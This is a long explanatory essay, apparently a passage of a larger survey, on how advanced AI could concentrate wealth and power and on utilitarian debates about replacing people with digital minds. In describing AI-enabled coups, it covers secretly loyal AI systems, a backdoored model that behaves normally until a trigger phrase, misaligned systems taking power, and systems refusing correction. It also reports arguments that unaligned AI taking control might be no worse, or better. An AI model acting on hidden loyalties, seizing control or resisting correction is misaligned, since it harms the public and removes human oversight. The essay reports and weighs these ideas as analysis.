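Small differences in returns would then compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and one earns 10 per cent a year while the other earns 8, the first will be about six times as rich after a century. Founders of new companies now sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines are the entrepreneurs. A family that spent its inheritance would have no wages to rebuild it. The gap between countries might also stop closing. Poor countries have caught up partly by using imported equipment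 to make underused workers more productive. This no longer works when machines replace labour, a point Trammell and Patel credit to Korinek and Stiglitz. Income from natural resources would not make up for the loss, since it is only about 5 per cent of world income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and among them to those who saved most and invested for the longest term. Their conclusion assumes that machines can replace all labour, the rich keep saving, and no war, confiscation or reckless heir breaks up the fortunes. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, adds that they also implicitly assume the world continues to support humanity at all. If AI systems took control, legal ownership of a robot factory might be worth nothing.

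Even a tiny share of an enormous economy could provide a comfortable life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could produce enough for everyone to live lives that today's billionaires would envy. But people without capital would still depend on others to share the wealth.

### Jobs and pay in 2025 and 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), by three Stanford University economists, provides the best-known evidence on jobs. It used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. There was no similar fall among experienced workers in the same occupations.

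Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19 per cent. It uses a simpler measure that does not adjust for changes at each firm, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 13 per cent. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed three fifths. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the second.

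Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Young people's employment fell most where people used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was steady or rising where AI mainly helped workers do their jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the theory that expensive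 borrowing caused it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a national survey and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and unemployment among them is usually highest. The unemployment rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

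Both results could be right. A graduate who cannot find a job as a programmer might become a shop manager, which would lower employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The evidence is consistent with AI closing some routes into professional work, but it does not yet show that AI has made it harder for young people as a group to find jobs.

The labour share has fallen further than the employment figures might suggest. It was 52.7 per cent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). By a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of all American income in the same quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to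 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues' observation that payments for labour had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century is becoming outdated.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income. The official share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). In the years after 2010, it was mostly between 54 and 57 per cent (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). More than half of the fall since 2000 therefore came well before language models could do useful work. The drop during 2026 was much smaller, from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter to 52.7 in the third.

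Pay has continued to rise, but more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent and hourly pay by 0.7 per cent after inflation. This resembles, on a tiny scale, the case in the example where wages hold but workers' share of income falls. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, hardly faster than its average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Whatever AI has done inside the companies that build it, the wider economy is still far from one in which machines do nine tenths of the work.

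### Who owns the leading AI companies?

The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI. If Albrecht is right that chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, chips that cost $100 billion would be worth about $34 billion after three years. A company can therefore lose an early lead, but only to rivals with a great deal of money.

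Several of these companies are publicly traded, so anyone with savings can own a small part of them, and pension funds spread the ownership further. But owning shares doesn't always bring control. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that give him most of the votes, so other shareholders can receive much of the profit but can't overrule him.

Ordinary investors have found it harder to buy into newer AI companies. Trammell and Patel complain that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while an American with a workplace pension could not. They report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small investors can invest indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. If the leading AI companies sell shares to the public, buying in will become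 easier, but founders, employees and large investors will already have received much of the gains from early growth.

Falling prices work against this concentration. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped steeply, and developers, many of them Chinese, release capable *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A company cannot charge much for a service that its customers could get almost free elsewhere. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about people who own all the wells in a desert. If the owners dig enough new wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and most of the benefit goes to the people who drink it.

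Cheap AI limits the profits of AI companies but does not protect wages. If a system can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, few employers will pay a person $200 to do it, whether the system belongs to one company or to everybody. The labour share in the example fell to 7 per cent without any monopoly. Competition would instead move the gains to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, land, electricity and the businesses that use AI. Consumers would also gain from lower prices.

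### From wealth to political control

Great wealth does not by itself allow anyone to rule a country. A billionaire must still pay taxes and obey the courts, as long as officials and police enforce the law. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power illegally, because the group would need fewer people to cooperate.

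A head of state might insist that military and government systems follow personal orders instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a system to serve them, and the hidden loyalty would spread to every ministry or army that adopted the system. The leaders of a single project might keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would make them better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than the authorities meant to restrain them.

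Economic concentration makes each of these easier. If only a few companies can afford to build the best systems, only a few people decide how to train them, and governments must buy from those companies. Rapid growth could make this worse, because a company or country with a lead might soon outgrow those trying to control it. But wealth doesn't always bring control over automated systems. A president with modest savings could misuse an automated army, while a rich person who merely owned shares in hundreds of companies could not.

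Speed would also weaken the institutions meant to prevent a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Courts and legislatures, which often take months to act, might respond to a seizure of power only after it had succeeded.

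Anyone who used AI systems to take over a country would also be in danger, because they would have to trust those systems when few people were left who could restrain the systems. If the systems were misaligned, they would be in an excellent position to keep the power for themselves.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep enough power to prevent this even once the economy no longer needed them. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that a society could deliberately keep destructive power widespread, much as many people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. But a ruling group would gain a great deal by disarming everyone else, whereas nobody gains much by keeping other people out of the gym. There is also a risk in spreading this power, since if enough people could do serious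 damage, one of them probably would.

### Taxing or sharing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. It would have to be global because investors can move their money. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade, and with returns of 100 per cent, after one year. Robot factories also would not need to be near skilled workers, and might operate in international waters or in space.

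Albrecht objects that even a global tax could hurt workers, because savers can still avoid it by saving less. If investors insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means they will build a factory only if it returns at least 10 per cent. A factory that would have returned 8 per cent never gets built, so workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. He also notes that robots make extreme inequality plausible because people can build them easily and put them anywhere, but that this kind of capital is the hardest to tax.

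This seems right for an economy like today's, where most people live on wages, but it matters much less once wages are a small part of income. In the last column of the table, owners receive 933 and workers 67. A 10% tax on the owners' income would raise 93, so people would gain more than they lost even if the tax halved their wages, as long as it did not shrink the owners' income too much. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel admit, because growth in such an economy would come mainly from saving and investment.

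They also favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. About half of the money people leave behind is money they happened not to spend before they died, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Long-lasting family trusts could avoid such a tax, and it would raise little if people lived much longer. Taxes on land and other natural resources are harder to avoid, because nobody can move land abroad, but they cannot raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of income at present.

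A government could instead own part of the automated economy and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with a fund built from its oil revenue. If the public owned a fifth of the capital and machines in the table's last column, it would receive 187, nearly three times what people earned in wages. The stakes would be cheapest to buy before the companies became so valuable. But a government that profited from AI companies might be reluctant to regulate them, and a single public fund would give whoever controlled the government even more power. Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid that problem. However, some people would sell their shares, and if there were no wages they might never be able to buy them back. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend their assets, which would protect them but restrict their freedom somewhat.

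### Broad access and checks on command

Redistributing income would not prevent a coup, since a ruler who commanded the army could cancel everybody's dividends. To prevent extreme concentrations of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. A legislature or court with access to systems as good as the government's would have a better chance of detecting and resisting an illegal plan.

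Broad access also helps people who want to do harm. An open-weight model might break a company's hold on the market, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer could not withdraw it afterwards. One compromise is to give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems without letting everyone download them. This protects the public less if the institutions all depend on one supplier, which could cut them off.

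Other safeguards would restrict the people who give AI systems orders. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse plainly illegal commands, require several officials to approve the most dangerous uses, and keep records that outsiders can inspect. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a government adopted a system. But a secretly loyal system might pass an audit by behaving normally, as one of the models in Betley and colleagues' experiments did until somebody used a trigger phrase.

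Training systems to refuse illegal orders also has risks. Such a system must judge what the law allows, and it might refuse a lawful order by mistake or refuse to let people correct it. This safeguard against a human dictator therefore conflicts to some extent with the safeguard against AI takeover, which is to build systems that do not resist human control. Developers could reduce the conflict by allowing a system to refuse to take part in a coup but not to deceive anyone or prevent its own shutdown.

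Companies and governments also have to adopt these limits early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A company that does not know whether it or a rival will end up ahead has reason to accept limits on the winner, but much less reason once it has won.

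## Does utilitarian ethics favour replacing people with machines?

Those who propose taxing robots or giving everyone shares in AI companies assume that the economy should serve people. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, regardless of who has it, so it gives people no special priority. A *digital mind* runs on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. If digital minds could get more happiness than people from the same electricity, a total utilitarian might have to prefer a world without people.

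Utilitarianism could endanger people in two ways. Somebody might build a powerful machine to maximise happiness, and it might kill everyone in pursuit of that goal. Or utilitarians might decide that machines should inherit the world. One can fear the first outcome without deciding whether utilitarianism is true, but whether to welcome machine successors depends on what is really valuable.

### Machines built to maximise happiness

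In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that gives people fifty years to choose a set of moral principles. The genie will then enforce them throughout the universe, exactly as stated, forever. If people choose hedonistic utilitarianism, which equates wellbeing with pleasure minus pain, the genie will fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. Each copy will endlessly repeat the most pleasant experience possible.

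A powerful AI system with the same goal might do something similar, though the details would depend on how its programmers defined pleasure. Some neuroscientists think that certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations. A machine that maximised this gloss in human brains could rewire people to feel the greatest pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. If pleasure meant any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds that each raised its reward signal to the maximum.

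Other utilitarian goals have similar problems. A machine that minimised human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that satisfied as many human desires as possible might change the desires, because people want inconsistent things and often want what others have. Making everybody want only to lie quietly on the ground would be easier than building a world that pleased them all.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants an AI system to promote happiness and therefore needs an exact rule for scoring possible outcomes. *Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom explains that a machine making it efficiently would leave out every part of a mind that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, language and the senses. It might simulate the remaining parts crudely, or have many minds share most of their machinery.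 If its definition of pleasure were slightly wrong, these shortcuts could remove the pleasure as well, leaving the universe full of machinery that felt nothing.

Present language models can predict that people would object to all this, so it now seems less likely than it did in 2012 that a machine would do it by misunderstanding its instructions. But a machine could make hedonium without misunderstanding anything. If pleasure is the only thing of value, a perfectly informed machine ought to make hedonium. Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of such worlds as evidence that people value other things too, which supports Yudkowsky's argument about the complexity of value. A hedonist could reply that people are bad at judging worlds so unlike their own.

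### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more wellbeing from people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give the monster everything, including their lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human lives, but noted that a large enough population could have the same effect.

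In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could outnumber people and have better lives. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a *super-beneficiary* rather than a "utility monster", because they think "monster" could be offensive.

Digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime, because copying a program takes moments if the hardware is available. They would also be cheap to keep, since they need no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one person for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain could experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year. It would need much more hardware, but a wealthy digital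 mind could buy extra life in a way that no person can.

Digital minds might feel more pleasure too. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasures, and evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without these limits, whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human agony.

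The argument does not depend on hedonism. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers refuse to count such odd preferences, but engineers could give digital minds ordinary desires for love or knowledge and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. If wellbeing consists of goods such as friendship and achievement, a machine could keep more friends and pursue longer projects than any person.

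A critic who doubts that machines could feel superhuman bliss still has to account for how numerous and inexpensive digital minds could be. Every version of the argument would fail if digital minds didn't matter morally, but nobody can yet show that they don't.

### How different theories rank the outcomes

Suppose 100 people live on 100 units of resources, and each has a wellbeing of 10. If they had only 50 units, each would have a wellbeing of 9. One unit could instead support ten digital minds, each with a wellbeing of 8.

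| World | People | Digital minds | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing | Total for existing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Shared equally | 100 | 500 | 4,900 | 8.2 | 900 |
| Digital minds only | 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 0 |

Total utilitarianism ranks the world without people highest, even though each digital mind is worse off than a person is now. *Average utilitarianism*, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per individual, gives the opposite order. But it favours keeping people here only because they are better off than the digital minds. If each digital mind had a wellbeing of 20, the averages would be 10, 18.2 and 20, and the world without people would come first.

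On *person-affecting* views, the value of a choice depends on how it affects particular individuals. A strict version counts only people who already exist, so creating happy new ones adds no value. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". The strict version ranks the worlds by the last column, however happy the digital minds would be. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born later, so most people would reject it. A weaker version could give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

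Person-affecting views protect people much less once digital minds exist, because the digital minds then count too. Someone who saw no reason to create them might still have to give them most of the resources once they existed. The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this as a reason not to create beings whose claims would override ours.

Ordinary political principles could have a similar effect. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, so that each receives $10,000. If 9.9 billion digital minds gain the same right, each share falls to $100, which might support a digital mind but not a person. If every mind also had a vote, digital minds would outnumber human voters by 99 to 1. People could avoid this by limiting the copying of digital minds or by giving themselves special privileges, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments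 for privilege to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals.

### A compromise

Shulman and Bostrom favour sharing resources between people and digital minds. They compare giving everything to people, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and people 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. People might find the split at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous.

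Bostrom suggested a similar bargain in his 2014 book, in which the Milky Way would be kept for people and animals while the rest of the accessible universe became hedonium. Olle Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to what we should do with this one, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that billions of people are still alive. Keeping the Milky Way might mean 10²⁴ flourishing beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be far worse than any crime in history if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Häggström admits that he too would prefer to keep the Milky Way.

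His objection is a good one if a utilitarian can choose between the two outcomes, but it is weaker if the utilitarian might lose. If demanding everything carries more than a one in 10,000 risk of getting nothing, accepting 99.99 per cent is better on average.

People might find it hard to enforce the bargain once digital minds were more numerous and more capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect people's share. To check that this is fair, they ask whether we would accept similar rules for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely limit reproduction. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share a vote. Similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory.

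Designing minds to approve of the arrangement is more troubling, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because it has no natural ones, and that they may be able to do so without causing inner conflict. This shows that the design need not harm the digital mind, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is just, because a mind designed to agree would also agree to unfair terms.

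### Would machines that seized control produce less wellbeing?

The compromise assumes that people decide which digital minds to create. In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett considered *unaligned* AI systems, which do not share human preferences and might take control without permission. He argued that, if total utilitarianism is true, control by these systems would not be clearly worse than human control.

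Utilitarians often say that human extinction would be terrible because it would waste a vast future. This argument works for an asteroid impact, which could leave no civilisation behind. AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, so a utilitarian has to explain why that civilisation would be worth less than a human one.

Barnett considers two explanations: that unaligned systems would be less likely to be conscious, and that they would be less interested in creating happy beings. He doubts both. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and people, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm, so it may be common in complex minds. A machine could also enjoy reaching a goal that seems pointless to us. Barnett does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than a machine's desire for a paperclip.

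Few people are total utilitarians about creating happy beings. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres, even if the data centres held immense numbers of happy minds. AI systems that learned moral ideas from human writing might be about as utilitarian as people are, or more so.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Barnett had overlooked the main source of value. He expects almost all the wellbeing in a very good future to come from deliberate efforts to create it rather than as a by-product of economic activity. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could produce far more wellbeing than one that happened to enjoy designing chips.

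Suppose people would devote 1 per cent of all resources to creating good lives and unaligned machines would devote 0.1 per cent. If deliberate effort produces 1,000 times as much wellbeing as other uses of the same resources, human control leads to about 5.5 times as much total wellbeing as machine control. If deliberate effort produces only ten times as much, human control leads to just 8 per cent more.

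Greenblatt expects people to do better than machines because they could reflect for a very long time with the help of wiser advisers. He thinks thoughtful people would reach conclusions closer to his own. Even a minority could achieve a lot. If 90 per cent of people mainly wanted status, they might spend their money on land on Earth, and the other 10 per cent could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

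Barnett answered that a utilitarian should not care why somebody creates wellbeing. A machine that made itself extremely happy for selfish reasons would add as much value as one that made another machine equally happy out of kindness. He also saw no strong reason to expect people to be kinder than machines. Greenblatt responded that selfish agents make only themselves happy, and ten billion happy people would be very few compared with the number of minds the same resources could support.

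Greenblatt seems right that deliberate efforts to create happiness would matter most, since nobody designs ordinary production to create as much happiness as possible. That leaves open whether people or machines would make more of those efforts. His answer and Barnett's both rely on guesses about what machines would want after taking over.

Another critic argued that utilitarians should prefer human control because we know that some people share their values. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, people hold a thousand of them, and utilitarianism is one of the thousand. If each set that people hold gets an equal share of the future, utilitarianism gets a thousandth. If machines draw their values at random from the million, utilitarianism gets a millionth on average. Barnett objected that we don't know the values of the next human generation either. The critic answered that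 future people will have much more in common with us than machines will. This is probably true, but machines that learn from human writing would not draw their values at random, so the real difference is likely to be smaller than in the example.

### The attack on utilitarians in 2026

Dan Hendrycks, who earlier argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems, attacks utilitarian reasoning about AI in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He argues that total utilitarianism is unusually common among the people who shape AI at the leading companies. Many of them come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

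Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge. Utilitarian employees might then release systems capable of taking control, because they believe the limits would waste an immense amount of future wellbeing. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the American government should eventually block it. Accelerationists want machines to succeed people because machines will be more intelligent, but he considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their ideas sound kinder and are more popular.

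The article describes the theory fairly. Total utilitarianism does imply that people should give way to machines if this would produce more wellbeing and no compromise is possible. The article is less fair to particular utilitarians and to philosophers it associates with them. It cites Shulman and Bostrom as philosophers who "seem comfortable" with surrendering the future to AI, and quotes their statement that digital super-beneficiaries would greatly increase total wellbeing. But in the same paper, Shulman and Bostrom warn that a naive way of respecting such beings could be disastrous for humanity, and they look for ways to protect people permanently.

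Hendrycks mentions the compromise but says it would leave people living in a "terrarium". If the resources were the hundred billion galaxies that Bostrom mentions in his book, 0.01 per cent would be ten million galaxies. Hendrycks also predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between people and AI would almost certainly choose AI. But Bostrom wrote in 2014 that he was inclined to keep the Milky Way for people even if morality required turning it into hedonium.

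The evidence about AI companies is thin. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one researcher's impression. Hendrycks also lists marriages and shared houses, which show that people know each other but not what they believe. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* calls Hendrycks's article excellent but says it gives the impression that effective altruists are generally happy for humans to go extinct.

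Some utilitarians do want machines to take charge. Matthew Adelstein, whom Hendrycks quotes, argues that we should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Hendrycks's best point is that even if such views are uncommon, a few people with access to a powerful system could act on a theory that most of the public rejects, and everyone would bear the risk. Williams (2026) made a similar charge in November, six days before the Axios report on handing authority to AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future.

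### Caring more about those connected to us

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes an alternative to utilitarianism. An agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, w, after multiplying it by their connectedness to the agent, c:

value = sum of c × w

Egoists give themselves a weight, c, of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarians give everybody 1. Eigenism sets c between 0 and 1, according to how much of the agent's identity, including memories, values and relationships, another individual carries. Under eigenism, parents may therefore save their own child from a fire instead of two strangers, and a government should similarly give more weight to those who carry its community's history and way of life.

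Hendrycks applies this to a version of Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, the implication of total utilitarianism that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Suppose a billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, and a hundred trillion AI systems could each have a wellbeing of 0.01. The AI systems' total wellbeing would be ten times as large. Under Eigenism, individuals who carry the same information divide the credit for it. Generic AI systems would share only general knowledge and language with the community, so adding more of them would divide the same credit among more systems, and their combined value could not exceed a fixed limit.

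This weighting rules out replacing people with barely happy machines, but not with extremely happy ones. Suppose a community carries all of its own pattern and its members have a wellbeing of 10, so its score is 10. Digital minds trained on human writing might together carry a tenth of the pattern. Replacing the community with them would reduce the score to 0.1 if their wellbeing were 1, but raise it to 100 if their wellbeing were 1,000. Hendrycks's proof assumes that the newcomers are less happy than the existing members. He dismisses the utility monster because it has no connection to the community, but an AI system that learned from the community's books would have one.

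*Eigenism* is also sometimes unfair to utilitarians. It says they may try to unleash rogue AI systems but doesn't name anyone who has proposed this. It describes a utilitarian mayor who would sell Chicago's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. A utilitarian could answer that officials who betray the public like this destroy the trust that people's wellbeing depends on. The argument about a hundred trillion barely happy AI systems applies only to total utilitarianism, since average utilitarianism would reject the trade.

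Another problem with eigenism is that it could allow a majority to discount the suffering of an unfamiliar minority, since people usually share more history and culture with their own nation or religion. Utilitarianism does not allow this, because it weighs everyone's suffering impartially.

### Utilitarian reasons against replacement

Even a total utilitarian has reasons not to replace people, at least for now. If machines cannot be conscious, and wellbeing requires consciousness, a universe of apparently blissful machines would contain no wellbeing. Suppose the digital minds in the table have a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. The world without people then has an expected total wellbeing of 800, less than the 1,000 that people have now. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected total is 4,000, and a strict total utilitarian would favour replacement despite an even chance of destroying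 everything of value.

Replacement is also irreversible. People who remain in control can study consciousness and create digital minds later, but extinct people could not return if the machines turned out to feel nothing. If the machines are as likely to be conscious as not, finding out first is worth 4,500 on average, because it yields 8,000 if they are conscious and 1,000 if they are not. A total utilitarian would lose very little by waiting, since a century is one ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years.

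Barnett replies that waiting leaves the choice to people later, who might never choose what a utilitarian would want. In the example with even odds, waiting is better than immediate replacement only if there is at least an 86 per cent chance that people would go ahead with replacement after learning that machines were conscious. This is a serious objection for anyone who is already fairly confident that machines would be conscious. But if the chance of consciousness is 10 per cent, waiting is better whatever people would do later.

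Conscious machines might also suffer. Shulman and Bostrom think preventing this is extremely important, because the same advantages that could make digital minds superhumanly happy could make them superhumanly miserable. If people stayed in control, they could at least refuse to create such minds.

Replacement could also kill everyone now alive. Total utilitarians count those deaths as a great loss, though a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it. Barnett, who puts more weight on people now alive than total utilitarians do, supports work on alignment for this reason. But he opposes long delays, because advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing.

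Concern for people now alive can support either speed or caution. Suppose someone expects to live 40 more years without advanced AI, or 120 with it if all goes well. To maximise their expected lifespan, they should accept any risk of immediate death below two thirds. But they should also welcome a five-year delay that cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The delay would add about 12 years to their life expectancy, and they are unlikely to die while waiting unless they are old or ill.

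Utilitarians might also be wrong about ethics. One way to allow for this is to multiply the stakes under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is correct. The stakes in creating digital minds are so high under total utilitarianism that the theory could determine the choice even if it were probably false. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to reserve some resources for existing people, even if using everything to create super-beneficiaries would probably be best. The moral parliament that Hendrycks proposed in 2023 could reach this outcome through bargaining. Delegates for total utilitarianism might hold 90 per cent of the seats and still agree to leave people 0.01 per cent of the resources, in return for the other delegates' support on questions that mattered more to the utilitarians.
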